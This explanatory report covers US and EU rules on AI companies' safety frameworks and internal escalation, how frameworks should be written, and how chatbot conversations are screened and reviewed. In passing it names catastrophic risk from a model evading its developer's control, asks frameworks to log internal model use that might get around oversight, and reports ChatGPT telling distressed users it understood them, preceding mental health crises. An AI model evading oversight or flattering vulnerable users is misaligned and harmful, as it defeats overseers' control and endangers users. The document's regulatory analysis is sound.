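# Safety Documentation and Internal Escalation at AI Companies: What the Rules Expect and How Regulators Check

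## The two duties, and which companies have them

Safety documentation is an artificial intelligence company's written account of how it assesses and limits the risks of its models. Internal escalation is how a warning inside the company gets from whoever notices it to someone who can act on it. The warning may be a conversation in which a user describes a planned attack, a model that has evaded its developer's controls, or an engineer's memo about a skipped test. For most of the industry's history, companies chose how to do these things and whether to do them at all. Since 2025, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned parts of both into legal duties.

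The duties come from two bodies of rules. One covers catastrophic risk from the most capable models and applies only to the few companies that train them. The other covers harm to individual users, such as a teenager who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and also applies to small firms. A company like OpenAI, which trains such models and runs a public chatbot, has to deal with both.

### Catastrophic risk from the most capable models

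The California Legislature acted first. Its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train a model that began below it.

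A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the documentation duties apply only to these companies. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk (California calls it a "frontier AI framework"). Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who raise concerns. The civil-penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no fine for breaching their duties.

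By definition, a catastrophic risk must meet two conditions. First, the harm must amount to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Second, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. Some summaries, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, list the two conditions as alternatives, which would make the law much broader than it is. Under the law's text, a suicide that follows months of chatbot conversations falls far short of the threshold, however much the chatbot contributed.

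New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote it, uses California's two thresholds and much of California's wording. It covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. It also adds a requirement similar to a license, under which a large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the developer's major owners and three contacts for officials.

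Illinois signed its version on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, again uses the same thresholds. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to hire an independent auditor every year begin on January 1, 2028. Lawyers have described these dates inconsistently. One passage in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) seems to put transparency reports and incident reports under the 2028 date too. The statute applies that date only to the framework and the audit, so a careful developer will treat the other duties as due from 2027.

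The European Union's AI Act covers more companies. It places documentation duties on everyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and heavier ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, can use it to show compliance. Those that don't sign must show compliance by other means.

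### Harm to individual users

Companion chatbot laws partly cover what a company must do when one user is in danger, which the catastrophic-risk laws do not address. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations, but not bots used only for customer service. New York's law on AI companions has applied since November 5, 2025. Both laws require a crisis protocol, a written procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Neither has a compute or revenue threshold, so a ten-person start-up that runs a companion app on another company's model has this duty. OpenAI may have it too, because the definitions depend on what a chatbot does, and people use general assistants for companionship whether or not the maker intended it.

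Consumer-protection law is older and broader still. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the states have their own versions. These laws contain no special rule for safety teams, but a regulator can use them to sue a company that misled the public, including about safety. A company that announces that trained staff review every threat of violence has in effect committed itself to doing so. SB 53 has a similar but more direct effect, because a large frontier developer breaks the law if it departs from its own published framework.

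| Rule | Companies covered | In effect | How it binds | Main authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); most duties only above $500 million revenue | January 1, 2026 | Statute | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, with a link to New York | January 1, 2027 | Statute | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
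| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | Statute | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model providers; heavier duties presumed above 10^25 operations | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement August 2, 2026 | Statute | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Published July 2025 | Voluntary; helps show compliance | AI Office |
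| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators of any size | January 1, 2026 | Statute | Courts, through private lawsuits |
| New York AI companion law | AI companion operators of any size | November 5, 2025 | Statute | Attorney General |
| Deceptive-practices law | Most businesses | Long in force | Statute, applied to a company's own public promises | Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general |

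### The five parts of an escalation path

A company can publish a framework without anyone there acting on it, but escalation has to work in practice, even late at night. An escalation path is the fixed route by which a warning sign passes from the person or system that notices it to someone with authority to act. It has five parts: a signal, a reviewer, a decision-maker, an action and a record.

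Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his former boss "will be sorry on Friday" and asks which entrance the staff use. An automated system flags the conversation, which is the signal. The reviewer, a trained member of the safety team, opens it and finds that two weeks earlier the man named the office and mentioned buying a gun. She isn't authorized to contact the police, so she sends the case and her notes to the decision-maker, an on-call manager who is. He judges the threat to be real, suspends the account and gives the police what the company knows (a "referral"). The suspension and referral are the action. The record is the log of when the flag came in, what the reviewer and the manager each saw, what they decided and why.

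A company can lack any one of the parts even when the others work well. It may have excellent detection but nobody on shift to read the flags. Its reviewers may recognize a danger but have no one to call. It may also act well but keep no log, and then struggle to show a regulator months later that it acted.

The same scheme fits the other kinds of warning. When a model tampers with its monitoring, the signal is probably an alert from the company's own systems. When an employee thinks a risk assessment is wrong, the signal comes from the employee. SB 53 sets out parts of the path for these two cases. The framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents, and large developers must give safety staff a channel for anonymous reports, which must reach directors every quarter. None of the laws in the table lays out the whole path for the man asking about entrances, so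 the company has to design most of it.

### From company promises to law

Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set capability thresholds and committed the company to putting specified protections in place before it trained or released models that crossed them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The commitments had no enforcement mechanism, so a company that missed the deadline risked little beyond embarrassment.

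California had meanwhile tried to go further with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, adopt safety protocols before training began, undergo yearly outside audits and report incidents within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a group of experts then wrote a report on what a better-founded policy would look like. SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, dropped all four requirements, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts. The new law largely made existing industry practice compulsory. The California Legislature justified this in the bill's findings by noting that the major developers already published frameworks, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

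*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this design. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law trusts them to devise their own risk management and publish the evidence, and it gives government bodies ways to check their claims. The report adds that legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may be dangerous, whereas disclosure produces evidence for the next law. The argument is reasonable, though it comes from people close to the subject: one author has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. It also depends heavily on verification, and SB 53 requires no independent audit.

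New York started with a stricter text. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and used a $100 million threshold in computing spending to determine which companies it covered. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The 2026 amendments replaced most of the bill's text with provisions modeled on California's.

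Some of the convergence has been toward stricter rules. New York and Illinois both adopted a 72-hour limit for incident reports, and Illinois also adopted a yearly audit, both of which California had dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the combined result a de facto national standard, because developers of these models operate in all three states.

New York's Department of Financial Services opened registration for large developers on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

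### Whether federal law will override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. As of early December 2026, federal law has not preempted any of the three frontier laws.

President Trump opened the campaign against state AI laws on December 11, 2025 with an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge those that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states and made those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible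 for some federal broadband money. It also reports that the White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly displace state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can strike down a state law in this way. He seems clearly right about the executive order, because a president can order federal lawyers to challenge a law in court, but a judge decides the case. The agency's theory is harder to assess because no court has ruled on it. Colorado might have provided a test, but the state rewrote its act in May 2026, before any ruling in the suits brought by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

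Congress could settle the matter, and its latest proposal would restrict states less than the one before it. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill that followed on July 23, the FRONTIER Act, would set national rules on risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas, according to Broadband Breakfast. Its backers want to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

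Those three areas are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would leave in place protections for minors, rules for companies that deploy AI, and laws that apply to businesses generally, which include much of the law on harm to users. Federal law could therefore govern a company's catastrophic-risk documents while state law still governed its crisis protocol.

Even that may be out of date, because on November 19 Trahan published an outline calling for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws less protective than itself. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the outline's chances there. The outline does not specify who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Until Congress passes a statute or a court rules, the January 1 deadlines in New York and Illinois still apply.

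## Writing the safety framework

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters. That wording gives companies a lot of discretion, because the law does not set a threshold, fix a number of outside testers or say how good an approach must be. A company that covered all ten matters in two pages of general assurances could at least argue that it had complied. *Trust but Verify* includes the level of detail among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

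A framework is more useful if a safety team member with a worrying test result can look up what has to happen next. It should also let an outsider check whether that happened. An entry fails this standard if nothing the company could do would breach it. The standard is stricter than anything in the statute.

Companies can start from a public-domain template by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It provides example language and placeholders, and draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. METR cautions that the template is not necessarily an ideal framework.

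### The ten matters in SB 53

The ten subjects listed below come from the statute and are in the same order. The remarks on good and bad entries apply the standard above.

1. Standards. The company explains how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. It should name each standard and edition, such as the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and record which parts it follows and which it has set aside. "Our approach is informed by leading standards" commits it to nothing.

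2. Thresholds. These are the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A usable entry describes something testers can observe, how they test for it and what result counts as crossing the line. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, so a test of weapons knowledge should compare people using the model with people who have only textbooks and a search engine. If the entry promises extra scrutiny for "dangerous" models and never defines the word, the company will end up defining it after the results arrive.

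3. Mitigations. Each threshold needs its own protections and some measure of whether they work, such as how many hours skilled attackers needed to get past a filter. The typical empty entry is a menu: protections "may include" filtering, monitoring and access controls. A company that adopted none of them would still be telling the truth.

4. The decision to deploy. The statute covers extensive internal use as well as release to customers. The entry should identify who reads the assessments, what they may decide and what happens when they disagree. It should also define "extensively", perhaps as use by more than a set number of staff, or any use in which the model can change the company's own code. A framework that deals only with public launches leaves out half of this item.

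5. Third parties. Readers need to know which outsiders test the model, at what stage, for how long, with what access and whether they may publish. "We work with external experts where appropriate" would be true of a company that had hired one consultant for an afternoon.

6. Updates. The company lists the events that make it revisit the framework. It also explains when a changed model counts as "substantially modified", because that triggers a new transparency report. One workable rule is that any further training that raises a dangerous-capability score by a stated amount counts. Calling the framework "a living document" answers neither question.

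7. Security of unreleased models. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model. A good entry specifies which attackers the defenses should stop, since keeping out a criminal gang is much easier than keeping out a foreign intelligence service. The statute mentions internal parties too, so an entry that covers only outside hackers is incomplete.

8. Critical safety incidents. The entry should show what monitoring would reveal each of the four kinds of incident, who is on call and which reporting deadlines apply. A weak one repeats the statutory definition and promises a prompt response.

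9. Internal governance. The framework needs named posts with stated powers and a deputy for each. If safety is "everyone's responsibility", nobody in particular has to stop a launch.

10. Internal use. A company may run a model on its own code for months before the public sees it, and the statute specifically mentions the risk that such a model gets around oversight. The entry should set out what the model can access, what logs its actions, who reads the logs and what behavior would make the company cut it off. Extending "the same high standards" to internal use means little, because many of the public safeguards, such as banning a user's account, do nothing there.

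The major companies already claim to do much of this, as the Washington research institution Brookings observes, so their main task is to turn those claims into commitments. Their lawyers have a reason to resist, because under the law a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the attorney general can later hold every precise promise against it. A vague framework is safer in court, at least until a judge decides how specific a framework must be to comply.

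A company can better address the lawyers' worry by keeping the commitments precise and including a procedure for exceptions that states who may approve one, on what grounds, and where they record it. An exception approved this way does not breach the framework. Because each one is recorded, frequent use of the procedure will be visible.

### What the EU Code adds

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree, in its chapter on safety and security, to decide in advance how much risk they will accept and to hold back a model that exceeds that level.

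Companies begin by defining risk tiers, levels of risk defined mainly by what a model can do. For each tier, the framework describes in general terms the protections the company would need. It must also include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, along with the assumptions behind that estimate. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. SB 53 requires nothing similar. The forecast is useful because security measures can take a year or more to build. A company that expects to reach the next tier in nine months can see that it is already late in starting them.

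Companies use acceptance criteria to decide whether the risk at a given tier is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) paraphrases Measure 4.1 of the Code as requiring a company to set measurable thresholds for each risk, explain how they guide its decisions, and justify them. Under Measure 4.2, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), decisions to develop, release or use a model depend on whether its risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company adds protections and repeats the assessment from the start. It must complete this full process at least once before it puts a model on the EU market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points that it has documented and justified, such as a stage of training or an expansion of user access.

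The Code also calls for a safety margin, a deliberate gap between what the tests show and what the company will tolerate. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that companies must consider past shortcomings in their evaluations and the chance that protections fail when they set the size of the margin. The margin matters because most testing errors underestimate what a model can do. Testers can show that a model can do something by getting it to do it once, but a failure may only mean that they used the wrong prompts or tools.

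Measure 8.1 is more specific about responsibilities than California's "internal governance practices". It separates four roles: owning a risk, overseeing the risk's owners, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it was done properly. In a typical company, these roles might belong to an executive, a board committee, a risk department and an internal audit team. The framework must describe how the company divides them and disclose whether and how governments or other outsiders influence decisions to proceed with a model.

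### What New York and Illinois add

New York's list of ten matters is the same as California's, but the New York State Senate changed the sentence that introduces it. A framework in New York must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter. Governor Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, according to IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists. How much detail the law requires will depend largely on the new office in the Department of Financial Services that administers it. The office can write regulations, and the statute specifically provides that it may consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks. California's statute gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power over what frameworks contain.

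New York's final law also omits whistleblower protections and the third-party audits of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The Illinois General Assembly kept California's wording for the ten matters, but an independent auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The audit should discourage empty entries more than the adjectives in New York's version do. An auditor has no record to check "we take safety seriously" against, but can check "the head of cyber risk approves every release" against the approvals on file.

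A company can write one document for all three states if it is detailed enough for New York and checkable enough for Illinois. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* and John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) both discuss the three laws together.

### One risk, written badly and well

Take an invented developer, Larkspur, and one risk: that its model, acting without supervision, breaks into a power company's network and causes over $1 billion in damage. That would fall within the cyberattack part of California's definition of catastrophic risk. Larkspur's first draft reads:

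> Larkspur takes cyber risk extremely seriously. We test our models for dangerous capabilities using leading benchmarks and apply robust safeguards before release. Our safety team monitors emerging threats and updates our approach as appropriate.

Every sentence could be true, and no release could ever violate it. The second draft covers the same risk in six parts:

> The model reaches the **capability threshold** if, without human help, it takes control of the target system in at least 20% of attempts on our simulated utility networks. To leave a safety margin, we apply the mitigations from 10%. The **test** consists of 200 attempts, 20 on each of ten networks that an outside firm built and that we have never used in training. Testers switch off the safeguards and give the model the best tools we have. Under the **mitigations**, only verified security companies may run the model unattended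 for more than an hour, filters must stop at least 95% of 1,000 attack requests that their designers have not seen, and copies used inside Larkspur have no connection to outside networks. The **owner** is the head of cyber risk, who can stop a release. Only the chief executive can overrule this decision, and must give the board written reasons within two days. We **re-assess** the model after six months, after any new tool or permission, after further training that uses more than a tenth of the original computing power, or when anyone gets past the filters. The **evidence on file** includes the exact model version, logs of all 200 attempts, the testers' notes on what they did not try, the filter results and the signed decision with any objections.

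Suppose the model succeeds in 26 of the 200 attempts, or 13%. That is below the threshold but above the 10% line, so the mitigations apply. If the attempts were independent, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 18%. But they aren't fully independent, because a trick that works once on a network will probably work there again, so the real range is wider and could include the threshold. The margin between the 10% line and the threshold allows for this uncertainty.

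The filters then stop 930 of the 1,000 attack requests, or 93%. The launch is planned for Monday. Under the first draft, someone would probably argue that 93% is robust enough to go ahead, but under the second the company has to delay. The engineers improve the filters and test them on 1,000 new requests, because reusing the old ones would overstate how well the filters work. The filters stop 961 of the new requests, and the head of cyber risk signs the release.

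The better entry still rests on a judgment, because nobody has shown that a 20% success rate on simulated networks corresponds to a material risk of a billion-dollar attack. Larkspur should explain its reasoning next to the figure. But a critic can now argue that 20% is too high, whereas the first draft was too vague to dispute.

### How three companies set thresholds and decide to release

The Future of Life Institute's comparison with the EU Code uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, so readers who need a particular detail should check the latest text.

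All three describe their thresholds in words, without a pass mark like Larkspur's 20%, so a lot depends on whoever interprets the tests. Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use them. OpenAI's similar "High" level covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and its "Critical" level covers new kinds of severe harm. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" by the extra harm a model could enable in particular scenarios.

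The companies differ more in what they require once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's version 2.2 required stronger security and deployment protections for such a model. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and during development for a model at the Critical level. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that reaches one of its levels. For some levels, which cover models that can speed up AI research, it also requires a safety case before large-scale internal use.

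In each company, management makes the final decision. At Anthropic, version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave it to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind leaves it to an "appropriate" governance body. OpenAI's process is the easiest of the three to hold to account, because its framework separates the people who advise from those who decide and those who can overrule them. An outsider would find it hard to check whether Google DeepMind had complied with its wording.

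OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie their protections to what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirms that the risk landscape has changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. Google DeepMind notes that its measures will protect society only if other developers take similar ones. Both points describe the problem reasonably, but including them in a framework makes a company's threshold depend partly on its least careful competitor.

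### Changing the framework and withholding parts of it

California, New York and Illinois have the same rules on revision. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review may end with no change. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of the three statutes defines "material", though moving a threshold or removing a test surely qualifies and correcting a job title doesn't.

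The 30 days seem to run from the change itself. If so, a company could raise a threshold on March 1, release a model under the new one on March 10 and publish its reasons on March 31. The transparency report due with the release would summarize the risk assessments and might reveal the change earlier. Arguably, though, the published version binds the company until it publishes another. The statutes don't settle the point, so a cautious company will publish the change before acting on it.

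The EU Code requires more self-examination. A company must assess its framework every 12 months once its model is on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate or its staff are not following it. A serious incident or near miss can be such a reason, even if it involves another developer's similar model. The assessment must list every departure from the framework since the last assessment, give the reasons, and include a plan for addressing further departures if they seem likely. METR's template, revised in November 2025, has separate headings for assessment triggers, assessment contents and the changelog.

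| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description required | How the company "approaches" ten matters | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As in California, from 2028 | High-level description, plus risk tiers, acceptance criteria and timelines |
| Regular review | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly | Every 12 months, or sooner with cause |
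| Explaining changes | Justification within 30 days of a material change | Same | Same | Changelog with reasons, version number and date for every update |
| Who sees the unredacted framework | No one outside automatically | No one outside automatically | The independent auditor | The AI Office, within five business days |

The state laws let companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years.

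A redaction has to be "necessary" on one of those grounds, so convenience isn't enough. Larkspur could fairly remove the layout of its simulated networks and note that publishing it would let people train models to pass the test. It would struggle to justify removing the 20% threshold, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from that figure and the public would learn a great deal. Blacking out a passage and marking it "confidential" breaks the rule, because readers can't tell what kind of information was removed or why.

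### Whether companies should set their own thresholds

Under all these rules, the company decides how much risk is too much. Critics object that a company can choose a threshold it expects to stay under and raise it if a model gets too close. SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its framework but not for changing the framework beforehand. Developers have the strongest incentive to do this just before a launch, when a delay is most expensive.

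The EU Code tries to deal with this through timing. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies still choose their own risk tolerance but must define the tiers beforehand. The Code lets a company update its framework, including the tiers, as long as it explains how and why, so CSET's conclusion that companies cannot adjust their risk tolerance flexibly ahead of a release seems too strong. But the Code does ensure that the AI Office receives the unredacted new version within days, and the Commission now has powers to act on it.

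There is a good case for letting companies change their thresholds. The science of testing models is young, and a threshold that looked sensible two years ago may turn out to measure the wrong thing. If legislators had written the tests of 2023 into law, companies would still be running them on models far too advanced for them. Bailey argues that disclosure duties should come first because the technology moves too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. A company that lowers its standards also has to publish its reasons, so researchers, journalists and its own staff can judge them.

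Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, dated May 14, 2025, narrowed the security standard for the company's next level of protection, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The company recorded the change in the policy's public changelog, but publishing it did not delay the release and would not have done so under SB 53 either.

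The second revision, version 3.0, published in February 2026, was much larger. The original policy had committed Anthropic to holding back a model until the required protections were in place. In the new version, Anthropic no longer promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. It also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and promised regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic explained that tests of dangerous abilities had been less conclusive than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that a careful company that stopped alone would leave development to less careful ones.

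Those reasons are serious, and the new risk reports give outsiders more to examine than before. But the best-known promise in any company's framework lasted only until the company found it too burdensome to keep, and no regulator had a say in the decision. The 30-day rule may not have applied, because Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and treats its scaling policy as voluntary. A company can therefore keep its most ambitious promises outside the legally enforceable document, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers both documents.

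Fast-moving science is a good reason to let companies change their thresholds, but not to let them do so days before a release and without outside agreement. A rule against applying a looser threshold to any model already in testing would still let companies update their thresholds as the science changes, and it would remove most of the temptation to loosen one to get a model released.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, reports that Governor Newsom proposed going further than current law on November 18, 2026. His proposal includes baseline safety standards for developers, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency powers to shut AI systems down, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The baseline standards would set a minimum standard for the thresholds that SB 53 now lets each company choose for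 itself, but the proposal is not law.

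## Finding and reviewing harmful conversations

A safety framework deals mainly with what a model can do. A company also has to notice what its users are doing, as when the man in the earlier example told a chatbot that his former boss "will be sorry on Friday". That takes a separate process, in which software searches conversations for signs of danger and trained staff read the ones it flags. The law leaves most of the design of this process to companies. OpenAI has described its process in some detail.

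### What the software looks for

Detection software finds the kinds of harm that people set it up to find. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's investigations team at first looked for problems like fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first signs of trouble came in March 2025, when users emailed the chief executive, Sam Altman, to say that ChatGPT had understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The reporters' newspaper, The New York Times, later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. By November OpenAI was also searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

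A company can catch this sort of gap by listing every harm its usage policy forbids next to the detector that covers it, which makes a missing detector hard to overlook. The list is less useful for harms the policy doesn't mention, but a company can look for those by studying conversations in bulk. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which its model Claude summarizes conversations, leaves out identifying details and groups similar ones. Staff can then spot unfamiliar patterns without reading individual chats. Anthropic also used Clio to check its detectors, and found false alarms in conversations about combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

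### How a case moves through review

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the stages, mainly for threats of violence. The first stage uses several kinds of software. Classifiers are models that score content for signs of a particular harm. OpenAI runs them on text, images and audio in real time, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Reasoning models are slower but can weigh a longer passage. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, and blocklists contain banned terms or addresses. Hash-matching rarely makes a mistake, but it can only find images that someone has already cataloged. A newly written threat has no cataloged fingerprint, so finding threats depends on the classifiers and reasoning models, which make many more mistakes.

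Much of what the software detects probably never reaches a person. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically responds by warning the user or blocking the answer, and it may stop the user from sharing the chat. But in the April account, trained staff assess an account or conversation whenever one "is flagged". The two descriptions are consistent only if "flagged" means something narrower than "detected", and OpenAI doesn't define it. Companies should define the word in such statements, because a regulator could otherwise read them as a promise that a person looks at every alert.

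The first reviewer reads the flagged messages, the conversation around them and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior over time. This context can show that a message is dangerous or harmless. A question about which entrance the staff use is harmless from a delivery driver, but it was alarming from the man in the example because of his earlier messages. Earlier messages may also show that a detailed murder plot is part of a novel the user is writing. The reviewer can then find that the user has broken the rules or may carry out violence, pass the case on for closer examination, or dismiss it as low risk.

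A limited number of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI may then notify the police, a decision discussed in its own section below.

When a user's conduct warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. An earlier OpenAI post, *Helping people when they need it most*, describes the reviewers as a small team with the authority to ban accounts themselves. This is a good arrangement because a reviewer who needs a manager's permission at night will sometimes wait until morning.

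When a company bans a dangerous user, it can no longer see what the user is planning, and the user may come back. OpenAI closed the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, but the shooter opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after the attack, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Companies can look for returning users by comparing phone numbers, payment cards and devices, but a determined user can change all three, and family members may share them. It is therefore better to send a matching account to a reviewer, with the old case file attached, than to ban it automatically.

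Banned users can appeal, and OpenAI reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". That wording is unfortunate, because an appeal should be able to change the outcome. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal, so that reviewers don't judge their own decisions.

OpenAI's account makes clear which stages a case should go through but gives no deadlines, staff numbers or error rates, so an outsider can't tell how long cases wait at each stage or how often reviewers get them wrong.

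### How many reviewers a billion users would need

Dangerous users are so rare that even a very accurate detector will flag mostly harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion weekly users, 1,000 of whom have conversations that show a serious danger. A detector catches 90% of them, or 900, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1 million people. Reviewing each flag for 10 minutes would take about 167,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 4,200 people.

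Each of those reviewers would read 240 flags a week and come across a real case about once every five weeks. People who almost never find anything tend to stop looking carefully, so the reviewers would probably miss some of the 900 as well.

The usual remedy is a second filter, such as a slower model that reads more of the conversation. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real flags and only 1% of the false ones.

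| | Detector alone | Detector and second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for reviewers each week | About 1,000,900 | About 10,800 |
| Real cases among them | 900 | 810 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 13 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | About 4,200 | About 45 |
| Real cases that no reviewer sees | 100 | 190 |

The second filter reduces the staff by 99% and gives each reviewer about 18 real cases a week, but no reviewer sees 190 of the 1,000 real cases. The detector missed 100 of these, and the second filter discarded the other 90 after the detector had flagged them. Those 90 are harder for the company to defend, because if one of those users kills someone, the victim's lawyers will find the flag.

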